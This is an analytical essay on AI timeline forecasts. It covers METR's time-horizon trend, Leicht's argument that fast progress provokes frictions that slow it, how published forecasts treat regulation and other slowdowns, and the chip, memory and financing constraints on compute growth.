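# Countervailing forces that AI capability forecasts tend to leave out

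## How AI forecasts extend trends, and the argument that fast progress slows itself

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, most often artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, across a wide range of fields. Some forecasters survey researchers, others use prediction markets, where people bet on when an event will happen, and others model how much computing power developers will have. Still others use trend extrapolation, which means taking a measured quantity that has grown steadily and extending its past growth rate into the future.

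Forecast dates differ widely. In early 2026, when Sarma and colleagues wrote, prediction markets and models of computing power pointed to the 2030s. In the latest large survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to use the machines. Rewording a question can move such answers by ten or fifteen years, so the 69-year gap is a crude figure. Still, the researchers clearly expected considerable obstacles to slow the economic effects of capable machines.

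Some obstacles to AI progress are responses to AI itself. Fast progress uses up chips, electricity and money, and it alarms voters, courts and governments. These countervailing forces slow the progress that causes them. Someone who extends a trend can easily leave them out because of how the trend is made.

### The time horizon

The trend behind many recent forecasts comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR assembled self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and paid skilled professionals to complete them while being timed. AI models then attempt the same tasks, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long skilled professionals take, that the model is expected to complete in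 half of its attempts.

To find that length, METR fits a curve for each model. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

where p is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t, α stands for the model's ability, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At a 50% chance the left side is zero, so log₂(t) = α/β, and that t is the horizon. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, which is shorter. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, has a 50% horizon of about four minutes.

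The time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. AI agents usually finish several times faster than people. The people used for comparison are more like new hires or freelancers than experienced employees who know the project. The tasks are also more clearly defined than most jobs because a program has to be able to grade the results. METR found that the models it tested did substantially worse when graders judged the work as a whole.

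*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, estimated that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with a hint of acceleration towards the end. OpenAI's o3 then had a horizon of about 110 minutes. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the horizon was doubling faster, about every 3.6 months, and that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

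### The straight-line calculation

If the trend in the November figures continues, the horizon will reach a working year, about 2,000 hours (50 weeks of 40 hours), in the autumn of 2028. Going from 27 hours to 2,000 is a 74-fold increase, or about 6.2 doublings, which would take about 22 months at 3.6 months per doubling. This calculation is equivalent to extending a straight line through the points on a chart whose vertical axis gives every doubling the same height.

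The answer depends much more on the doubling time than on the starting point. With the older figure of seven months, the same 6.2 doublings take 43 months, until the middle of 2030. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or about four months on the trend line.

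*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the horizons that forecasters infer from benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google have released on AI use inside the companies. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If they were too long only by a constant factor, correcting them would delay the forecasts by about five doublings, or a year and a half at the November pace. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations imply. This matters more, because slower growth makes the delay longer over time.

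Each doubling of the time horizon may also not represent the same gain in capability. Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated METR's earlier data, covering 228 tasks and 26 models, without assuming that difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a jump from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, the old assumption held fairly well. But their longest tasks were far shorter than a working year, and METR had warned that the older task set gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours. Anyone who extends the trend to a working year of 2,000 hours is guessing that the relation still holds there.

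Developers have lengthened the horizon by using more compute (the computing work that goes into training, testing and running models), better algorithms, more and better data, more researchers, and much more money to pay for it all. None of these inputs appears in the calculation. Nguyen and Fithian point out that even the models' release dates aren't used to estimate the horizons; the exponential trend appears only when someone plots the horizons against the dates. So a forecaster who extends the line assumes, usually without saying so, that the combined inputs will keep growing as they did before. Faster growth in one input can make up for slower growth in another, but only up to a point.

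A LessWrong post from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, bases its forecast partly on an input, compute. It estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Developers had been rapidly increasing the compute used for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, from a small base. Its share of the compute budget could not keep multiplying once it was already sizable. The slowdown had not arrived by November, when time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, which is still tenfold a year.

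METR considered fitting its horizon data with a logistic curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off towards a ceiling. It decided against this because the data had shown no evidence of slowing, and because tiny changes in the data greatly alter a ceiling estimated from the early part of such a curve. This reasoning is sound, but a constraint that has not yet begun to slow progress leaves no trace in the trend, so a forecaster can learn about it only from other evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats three paths to 2030 as plausible. Progress could slow or level off for lack of data or energy, continue at its current rate, or speed up sharply if AI systems begin to accelerate AI research.

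### Two kinds of feedback

Both departures from the trend line involve feedback, in which growth causes something that in turn affects growth. Balancing feedback slows growth. For example, a back road is quick when few drivers know about it, but as word spreads, more people take it until it is no faster than the main road. Word takes weeks to spread, though, and until then the early drivers have the road to themselves. Reinforcing feedback speeds growth up, as when someone holds a microphone too close to its loudspeaker and a faint hum builds into a howl.

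AI progress has both reinforcing and balancing feedback loops. We can't judge how strong a balancing loop is just from knowing that it exists, so we need to ask four questions about each force.

1. What sets it off? Some forces respond to spending, others to a new ability, others only once people have lost jobs or money.
2. How long does it take to act? On the straight-line calculation, a reaction that needs three years comes after models have already reached the working-year horizon.
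3. Which input does it slow? A shortage of chips limits compute and an adverse copyright ruling limits data. Either one sets the overall pace only if that input is the binding constraint, the one whose shortage is holding developers back at the time.
4. How do developers get around it? They may build somewhere else, pay more or substitute one input for another. What the detour costs them, in time and money, is the real strength of the force.

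### Leicht's argument that progress regulates itself

The policy writer Anton Leicht made a general case for balancing feedback in *Homeostatic AI Progress*, written after *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI overtakes human researchers within a few years. "Homeostatic" is a biological term for how a body keeps its temperature steady. Leicht argues that the faster AI advances and spreads, the more friction it meets, and that friction in deployment (putting models to use) also slows development (making better ones). He names three sources of friction.

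One friction is strain inside the companies. A popular product needs people for reliability, marketing, legal affairs and customer software, and then managers for all of them. Leicht thinks an organisation like that is worse at invention, and that growing severalfold quickly does more damage than growing gradually. Other organisations would not easily take over, because the leading developers hold contracts for the scarce best chips and build their own products instead of leaving that to others. He also doubts that nationalisation would make anyone more inventive. He considers this the weakest of his three frictions, and events so far have not supported it. METR's investigators found that progress at Anthropic, one of the leading developers, ran about twice as fast after October 2025 as in the year and a half before, so other factors more than made up for any strain there.

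The second friction is the limited supply of compute. Chip factories and power supplies take years to build, so decisions made long before largely fix how much compute exists in a given year. If models suddenly become very useful, customers want to run them, and developers have to find the chips to serve them, partly by taking chips from research. Rental prices for chips also rise, which makes the next training run more expensive. Leicht expects no relief from governments, since an army that finds a model useful will want to deploy it too. He also doesn't expect much help from efficiency gains. An agent that can work coherently for twice as long, and that people use twice as often, needs about four times the compute, while he estimates that prices fall about threefold a year. Users with critical needs will also want the best model, which is the most expensive to run.

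This friction could act fast, because a company can reassign its chips without building anything. Its effect depends on how developers divide their compute between research and customers, and on how fast their total compute grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's compute triples in a year while the share for research falls from 60% to 40%. Research compute still doubles, but it is a third less than it would have been at a 60% share, so its growth slows but comes nowhere near stopping.

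The third is public backlash. Leicht expects people to resent machines that move into art, personal relationships and their own trades, and expects politicians to exploit the resentment. He thinks rapid change makes backlash dangerous. He contrasts weaving, where machines arrived suddenly and craftsmen revolted, with farming, where mechanisation came slowly enough for workers to move to the cities and find other jobs. The *AI 2027* scenario has a US president so committed to AI that he ignores calls to regulate it. Leicht thinks politicians have an incentive to answer such calls, and that if one held back another would take up the cause. Part of this has happened. Nguyen and Fithian note that slowing AI down became front-page news in the United States in summer 2026, and that METR's own chart had already helped to stir up calls for a slowdown from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and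 Senator Bernie Sanders, among others. Publicity about the trend that forecasters extend could therefore help to slow it.

Leicht's title overstates the effect of the mechanisms he describes. A thermostat returns a room to a set temperature, but his three frictions don't set a speed to which AI progress must return. His closing image fits better. It is Amontons' first law, under which friction grows in proportion to the load. A heavier sledge meets more friction but still accelerates if pulled hard enough. Leicht doesn't estimate the size of any of the frictions, and he says he is not asking anyone to lengthen a timeline by a fixed amount.

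### The four escapes

Leicht considers four ways progress might escape these loops and doubts them all. In one, developers keep their best systems internal and continue their research without needing customers or provoking a public reaction. He objects that they will soon be seeking funding equal to a sizable share of a large country's output, and that investors and governments will want to see results at scale first. Developers already have internal models stronger than the ones they sell, but they still sell the weaker ones, so the separation is only partial and his objection about funding holds.

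AI might also spread by bypassing the institutions that would resist it, as when people generate their own pictures instead of hiring a graphic designer. Leicht accepts this for small matters, but where money or health is at stake, people want someone they can trust. That trust either builds slowly or comes through existing institutions, which are also slow.

He takes more seriously the idea that AI could ease the bottlenecks, through better chip manufacturing or through governments that manage the upheaval well. Early automation enormously increased factory output, and the growth of the administrative state similarly expanded what governments could do. He thinks AI could possibly have a similar effect, but that it would be hard and probably take a while. He says that if his argument turns out to be wrong, this is a likely reason.

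The remaining way for progress to avoid slowing itself is for AI to speed up AI research. Leicht gave two reasons to doubt that this would work. Capable engineers did not seem to be the bottleneck, since many second-tier developers employed plenty of them and had not made major advances. Past breakthroughs had also mostly opened new ways to use compute, so a breakthrough by an AI would run into the same shortage of chips. He conceded that his argument would not persuade readers who believe in an explosion driven by software alone.

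The first of those reasons has held up poorly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, METR concluded that the rate was plausibly 1.3 to 3 times what it had been, that AI's own work probably caused most of the gain, and that there was no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent more. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check the part that bears most directly on Leicht's argument. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence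 within a year.

His second reason could still hold. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) breaks the loop into steps: more capable models supply more research labour, which adds to the total research effort, which yields more capable models. The doubling at Anthropic rules out the strongest version of the compute objection, that extra labour would hardly help. But compute could still become a limit later, when researchers, human or AI, have more ideas than chips to test them on, or when the next algorithms work only at a scale of training that nobody can yet afford. Davidson has always thought this later limit more plausible.

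## What published AI timelines assume away, build in or leave out

A forecaster who agrees with Leicht that fast progress provokes resistance can treat that resistance in several ways, and the meaning of a published date depends on which one the forecaster chose.

A forecast can exclude a countervailing force by stating a condition, as in "AGI by 2030 if no government intervenes". Such a forecast gives no estimate of how likely intervention is. Someone who extends a past trend includes whatever was slowing progress during the period the data cover, at the strength it had then. A forecaster whose model has separate inputs can write a slowdown into one of them beforehand, for example by having compute quadruple every year until 2028 and only double each year after that. Economists call such an input exogenous because it is set outside the model and nothing that happens in the model can change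 it. An endogenous quantity is one the model calculates from its other quantities. A forecaster can also run the model without the force and then adjust the resulting date by judgement.

A forecast may also leave the force out entirely. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, includes a deliberately crude example. Frontier developers' revenue was about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025 and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world's output, around the end of 2031. The group gives this result a little weight, but notes that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off.

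### Conditions in the best-known forecasts

METR's straight-line trend doesn't model the inputs to AI progress, so it doesn't account for a slowdown in compute or hiring, or for any help that AI gives to AI research. The AI Futures Project adds that the time horizon may grow faster than exponentially even without such help, since an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. Of these three effects, only the slowdown would bend the line downwards.

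In her 2020 report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, then used forecasts of spending, chip prices and better algorithms to work out when a developer could afford it. Her median date for AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution was 2050. Her forecast therefore accounts for limits on money and chips through those inputs. But she said she had not tried to model outside events that might halt AI research, so the 2050 date assumes that no war or ban does so.

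The median researcher in AI Impacts' survey expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047. In the question, AI Impacts told respondents to assume that human scientific activity would continue without major negative disruption, and to consider whether the technology was feasible, not whether anyone had adopted it. A world war would clearly be a major disruption, but it is unclear whether a licensing law that delays each training run by six months would be. Two respondents who agree about both technology and politics could therefore give different dates.

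*GATE* (2025) describes a model by the research institute Epoch AI that forecasts AI and the economy together. In the model, investment increases effective compute, which increases the share of work that AI can automate, and the resulting economic growth funds further investment in AI. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* explains that the model draws on scaling laws, which are measured regularities linking compute to performance, and on semi-endogenous growth theory, in which each improvement takes more research effort than the last. The model therefore includes a force that speeds up AI progress, as growth funds more compute, and one that slows it, as new ideas get harder to find. It leaves out voters, courts and regulators. At its median settings it reaches AGI in 2034.

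Metaculus, a forecasting platform where volunteers submit probabilities and are scored for accuracy, attaches no such conditions. Its main AGI question asks when someone will first devise, test and publicly announce a general AI system. Anything that delays the announcement counts, including a chip shortage, a treaty, a war or a company keeping its best system to itself. This is closest to what most people mean by a forecast, but the answer doesn't separate the effects of these factors. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts for Metaculus's AGI thresholds moved from about 50 years away to about five. Forecasters may have come to expect faster technical progress, weaker resistance or both, and we can't tell which from the date alone. They may also not have considered regulation at all, even though the question leaves room for it.

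### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project publishes its model's inputs and results and each forecaster's manual adjustments, so readers can see how it treats each force. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

The December 2025 version uses METR's time-horizon trend to set how much effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms) an Automated Coder needs, then calculates when the leading company will reach that amount. Better algorithms come from research, which takes human staff, AI systems that do part of the work, and compute for experiments. The model calculates the AI systems' share of the work, which grows as better systems do more of the research that produces the next ones. The forecasters set the paths of the company's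 compute and human workforce in advance, with growth slowing over time.

That fixed path has a modest effect. With the median settings of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the new model reaches a slightly stronger milestone, the superhuman coder, in December 2031, about five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*. Slower growth in compute and staff accounts for about one of those years. Roughly another year comes from treating compute for experiments as an input to research, so that a shortage of chips eventually limits what a growing supply of AI coders can do. About two years come from expecting less help from AI before full automation, partly because the old model ignored diminishing returns to software research. Smaller revisions make up the rest.

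The shape of the curve matters more than the slowdown in compute and staff. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, prefers to model the time horizon as growing faster than exponentially as effective compute increases. When he switched to a plain exponential and kept his other settings, his date for the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034. That change moved his date about as much as all the revisions together had moved Lifland's, and about five times as much as the slowdown did.

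A fixed path can also go out of date. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, called the input series rough. Nobody had updated them since December, and by August he expected more spending on AI infrastructure than before, so the slowdown built into the model may have been too strong. The path also doesn't change with how much money AI makes in the simulation, whereas real investors would react.

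Forecasters use judgement to adjust for forces that the model leaves out. In December 2025 Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030, the model's result, to mid 2032, for two main reasons. The first was that the model implicitly assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms. He thought that modelling data properly would probably lengthen the timeline a bit, at least if developers can't rely fully on synthetic data (training material that AI systems generate). The second was that the model probably contained mistakes that nobody had found. He had made the same kind of allowance for the *AI 2027* model, moving its date from December 2028 to 2030, and was glad he had. Kokotajlo added one year to his own date. These adjustments are public, but the model offers no way to check whether a year and a half is too much or too little.

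Until August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had not settled whether their forecasts allowed for political delays. Their supplementary notes implied that they did, but in practice they had thought little about it, and some of them had explicitly assumed the opposite. When two of them gave different dates, readers could not know whether they were answering the same question. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they announced that all their forecasts would from then on assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. On that assumption, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Halstead's January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030.

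The condition "technically feasible" mainly excludes political reactions. The forecasts already include ordinary economic limits, since a company with unlimited money could build faster than the model's input path allows. By November the condition had narrower wording. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that an AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". A treaty or an agreed pause is plainly deliberate. It is less clear whether the condition covers a copyright ruling that makes training data expensive, or a town's vote against a data center, because the judge and the voters need not intend to slow AI.

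The table shows where each forecast puts two slowing forces and two accelerating ones.

| Forecast | Limits on chips and money | Bans, wars and other halts | AI doing AI research | AI improving chips and their production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's straight line | Past trend | Past trend | Past trend | Past trend |
| Cotra's 2020 report | Fixed path | Excluded by condition | Absent | Absent |
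| AI Impacts survey | Respondents' judgement | Major disruption excluded by condition | Respondents' judgement | Respondents' judgement |
| *GATE* | Endogenous | Absent | Endogenous | Endogenous |
| Metaculus AGI question | Forecasters' judgement | Forecasters' judgement | Forecasters' judgement | Forecasters' judgement |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | Fixed path | Unsettled | Endogenous | Added by judgement |
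| AI Futures Model, August 2026 | Fixed path | Excluded by condition | Endogenous | Added by judgement |

### Should a forecast assume that nobody intervenes?

Lifland and colleagues defend their condition on the ground that a forecast of what is technically possible is more informative than an attempt to weigh up every degree of slowdown. There is a good argument for this. The chance of reaching a milestone by some year T splits into parts:

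P(by T) = P(no slowdown) × P(by T, given no slowdown) + P(slowdown) × P(by T, given a slowdown)

People who study AI systems may know something about when a milestone would arrive with or without a slowdown, but they have no special knowledge of whether a slowdown will happen, which depends on elections, courts and diplomacy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one. A reader who thinks a slowdown is as likely as not gets an overall chance of 35%, while one who thinks a slowdown is 80% likely gets 20%. If the forecaster had published only the 35%, the second reader could not have adjusted it to fit their own view of a slowdown.

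Conditional forecasts are also more useful to anyone deciding whether to act. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasters focus on questions such as how a timeline changes under different investment or diplomatic scenarios, since an official can't tell from a probability alone whether a particular policy would change it. In August, the AI Futures Model team began to simulate the leading model's training run explicitly, and they can now estimate what happens if a policy reduces the compute available for AI development.

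The November forecast went further by calling for an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement, although its dates assume no pause. If the dates had allowed for one, they would have been later and the case for pausing would have looked weaker.

The objection to forecasts that assume no regulatory delay is that they may leave out the factor that matters most. If regulation delays AI by twenty years, a forecast that is right about everything technical will still be twenty years too early. Tight regulation has precedents in nuclear power and human cloning, and many scientists refuse to attempt cloning people. Advanced chips come from a small number of extremely expensive factories, which governments can supervise far more easily than software. The usual reply is that governments want powerful AI for themselves, and that people may not become alarmed until it has already arrived.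 These are reasons to think a long delay is unlikely, but a forecaster who assumes no delay has not weighed them.

Readers also can't use the formula without knowing the chance of a slowdown and the chance of reaching the milestone despite one, and forecasters who publish a conditional date rarely supply either. People also tend to drop the condition when they repeat the date. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, an older extrapolation, came with a warning that its results showed what would happen if current trends continued and were not its authors' overall view. The AI Futures Project's November forecast states its condition in the text, but its title says that the intelligence explosion (a rapid run of AI systems improving AI systems) looks like it "will happen" in 2027.

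The slowdown and the date are not independent. If Leicht is right, AI is most likely to provoke a reaction when it advances fastest, so the no-slowdown condition is least likely to hold in the scenarios with the earliest dates. But the formula limits how far a sceptic can lower the forecast. Someone who accepts the 60% chance by 2030 without a slowdown, and who thinks there is at least a 20% chance of no slowdown, has to put the overall chance by 2030 at 12% or more.

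The condition hides more when the forecast date is further away. For a milestone expected in 2027, only a reaction that takes effect within about a year can matter. That rules out most laws and court cases, but not an emergency order or a decision by the companies. For a date in the mid 2030s, there is time for several elections and for courts to settle cases that have barely begun. The condition therefore makes Kokotajlo's August median only a little less reliable, but it makes the later part of Lifland's distribution much less so. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive after October 2070.

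### Does the past trend already contain the frictions?

People who extend trends argue that the trend already includes these frictions, so subtracting them again would count them twice. AI companies have coped with chip shortages, export controls, lawsuits and bad publicity for years, and the time horizon grew exponentially anyway.

This is right for a friction whose strength stays the same. The observed growth rate already includes the slowdown from friction, and extending the trend assumes that the slowdown stays constant. At the November pace of 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon grows by about 3.3 doublings a year. Suppose frictions have been removing one doubling a year. If they keep removing one, the trend needs no adjustment, and a forecaster who subtracts another for the chip shortage counts friction twice. If they start removing two, growth falls to about 2.3 doublings a year,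 and the horizon reaches a working year in about 32 months instead of 22.

Extending a past trend understates any force that is getting stronger, and some are. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger projects take longer to complete and that investors become more cautious as the sums grow. A trend that formed when training runs were small reflects only the delays of small runs. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the real pace of progress with their scenario's. They didn't simply extend the measured pace, because they expected growth in training compute and staff to slow. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) separately estimates how much such a slowdown would delay a given capability, and moves a one-month time horizon from 2029 to 2033.

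A force can also have little visible effect on a trend until it becomes the binding constraint. Halstead discusses an example from the AI Futures Project's August update, which relies partly on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. AI systems sometimes make poor judgements or fail to do what their users want. This already reduces uplift, so Halstead reasons that it should "already be priced into the uplift trend". But engineers may need AI to be both reliable and technically skilled. If so, and if skill keeps improving faster than reliability, more skill will eventually stop helping and the trend will slow, although nothing in the earlier data would have shown it.

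A trend in one field also reflects only that field's frictions. Tadepalli (2026) makes this objection to the November forecast in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. AI research takes place largely on computers, where an experiment produces its own data. To outdo human experts at medicine or management, an AI may need data that someone has to collect outside AI research, and people who expect slow progress think this need will hold it up. METR's finding that Anthropic had sped up covers only AI research, so Tadepalli argues that it gives people who already believed in the data bottleneck no reason to change their minds. He finds the bottleneck plausible but hasn't decided whether he believes in it.

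No government has yet banned training larger models, so the trend doesn't include the effect of such a ban. The AI Futures Project suggests a rule of thumb, which is to expect a trend to last about as long as it has so far. METR's trend began in 2019, so by this rule it should run for roughly another seven years, far longer than the 22 months that the straight-line calculation requires. But the rule makes no allowance for a trend whose own progress makes people more likely to interrupt it.

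The same double counting can happen with forces that speed progress up. The AI Futures Project found a case in its own model, which uses recent data to estimate how much growth in effective compute lies behind each gain in time horizon. The team had assumed that AI assistance had not contributed to recent progress, so they underestimated that growth and made further gains look easier than they were. When the model then added AI's contribution to future research, it predicted the Automated Coder too early. The team corrected this in August.

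### Missing accelerators

Forecasters omit forces that would speed AI up as well as forces that would slow it down. The clearest case is automated hardware research, one of the escapes Leicht took seriously. The AI Futures Model leaves it out. Lifland accepts that hardware takes longer to improve than software, but thinks a year might be enough for automation to make a substantial difference. Largely for this reason, in December 2025 he put the chance that superintelligence (AI far better than the best people at nearly every mental task) would follow the Automated Coder within three years at 60%, up from the model's 43%.

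Halstead made his correction inside the simulations. The model sometimes produces a gap of many years between the Automated Coder and an AI that matches top experts at nearly everything, but he thinks automated chip production would make a gap of more than five years quite unlikely. So for each simulated future he randomly capped the gap at two years, five years, ten years or not at all. In a quarter of the simulations he also set a minimum gap of six months, to allow for steps in AI research that can't be done in parallel and that the model may have missed. The numbers are guesses, but few published forecasts use the same procedure to correct for both an omitted factor that would speed up progress and one that would slow it down.

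Other models leave out accelerating forces by assumption. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* treats compute for experiments as the only input to better algorithms, which rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. This assumption greatly simplifies the relation between compute and time horizon, but makes a compute shortage look more damaging than it would be if automated AI researchers could partly make up for it.

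A model can include an accelerator but underestimate its strength. The AI Futures Model has always included AI doing AI research. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7 by November. In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that it already had. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most forecasters had expected slower progress over the previous 18 months than occurred. Over that period, a forecaster who searched harder for missing brakes than for missing accelerators, and added every brake they found, would probably have made their forecast worse.

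## Chip supply, investment and construction times

Cotra's report and the AI Futures Model both set the growth of compute in advance, so their dates depend on whether companies can add it that fast. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a data center drawing one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs $38 billion up front. Before it can run, companies have to raise the money, make the processors and memory, put up the buildings and connect the electricity. They do some of this work in parallel, but the slowest part determines when the site opens.

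### Raising the money

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from large cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

Until recently these five companies could pay for new data centers out of what their businesses earned. But from early 2023 to early 2026, their capital spending grew about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow (the money a business brings in before it invests any) grew about 23%. Epoch AI extrapolated both trends and found that spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle's spending had already done so, and Microsoft's would not until 2028. All five remain profitable, because accountants spread the cost of a data center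 over its working life.

A company that spends more than it brings in has to use up savings, borrow or sell shares to keep expanding. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that Alphabet, Google's parent, raised $85 billion by selling shares and that Amazon sold bonds. Amazon had little choice but to raise money, because its free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell to $1.2 billion in the year to March 2026 from about $26 billion a year earlier, according to The Next Web (2026). The pace of building now depends more on lenders' and shareholders' views of AI, which can change in much less time than it takes to build a data center.

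So far, investors have been willing to finance AI infrastructure. In November 2025, when Anthropic's revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, it announced plans to spend $50 billion on computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces where nearly all of that money came from. For the chips, investors led by funds of the asset manager Apollo committed $34.5 billion to a company set up for this one deal. It buys racks of TPUs, Google's AI processors, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the investors, who can claim the racks if Anthropic stops paying. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, promised to cover most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without that promise, at 8.5% interest, while most of the protected debt pays 5.75%. Part of the difference is because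 the unprotected lenders are repaid last.

Five project companies borrowed $15.2 billion for the buildings. Their tenant, the cloud company Fluidstack, will sublet the space to Anthropic, and Google will cover part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

Epoch AI concludes that money is unlikely to be the binding constraint on frontier compute in the near term. Lenders agreed to much of the financing before Anthropic's revenue took off in the spring, which supports this conclusion. But the lenders got cheap protection from Broadcom and Google, suppliers that profit when Anthropic installs more TPUs, and a slump in demand for AI would hurt both companies at the same time as Anthropic. Broadcom, Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone hope to repeat the arrangement for more than 20 gigawatts of equipment by 2028. At the price of the first deal, the chips alone would cost up to $690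 billion.

Anthropic has promised to buy far more compute than it uses. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the prospectus for the company's stock-market listing, puts its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in cash. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, so at that pace the commitments would last twenty years. They make sense only if its spending keeps multiplying. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that its customers can leave at any time. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, has said there is "no hedge on earth" against buying too much compute. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) reported in April that he would rather lose some customers for a while than overbuy, though the size of the commitments suggests he was willing to take some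 of that risk.

### Making the chips and the memory

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design most of the world's AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. TSMC then joins the processor and memory on a shared base, a step called advanced packaging. TSMC and the memory makers need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. As Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains, output can grow only as fast as the slowest of these steps.

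A chip takes about three months to make in a working factory, or fab, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*, but a new fab takes five years from concept to volume production. Output over the next year or two therefore depends almost entirely on fabs that already exist or are already under construction, so a large order placed today mostly changes who gets the chips.

The slowest step in chip production has changed over time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) found that it was packaging in late 2024, when the four big designers took nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity. TSMC expanded, and the shortage eased during 2025 but did not end. Cortex Advisory, a research firm, cites a June 2026 estimate that the shortfall would narrow from about 20% to 10% by the end of the year.

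Memory then became the main bottleneck. Nvidia's newer B300 carries more than twice the memory of its H200, so demand for memory grew faster than the number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four designers used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging capacity, but only about 12% of its most advanced processor manufacturing. AI companies can get more processors by outbidding phone and PC makers for space in the same fabs, but they can't get more high-bandwidth memory this way because hardly anyone else buys it. Epoch AI expects processors to become scarcer too as Nvidia moves its next generation, Rubin, to a more advanced process.

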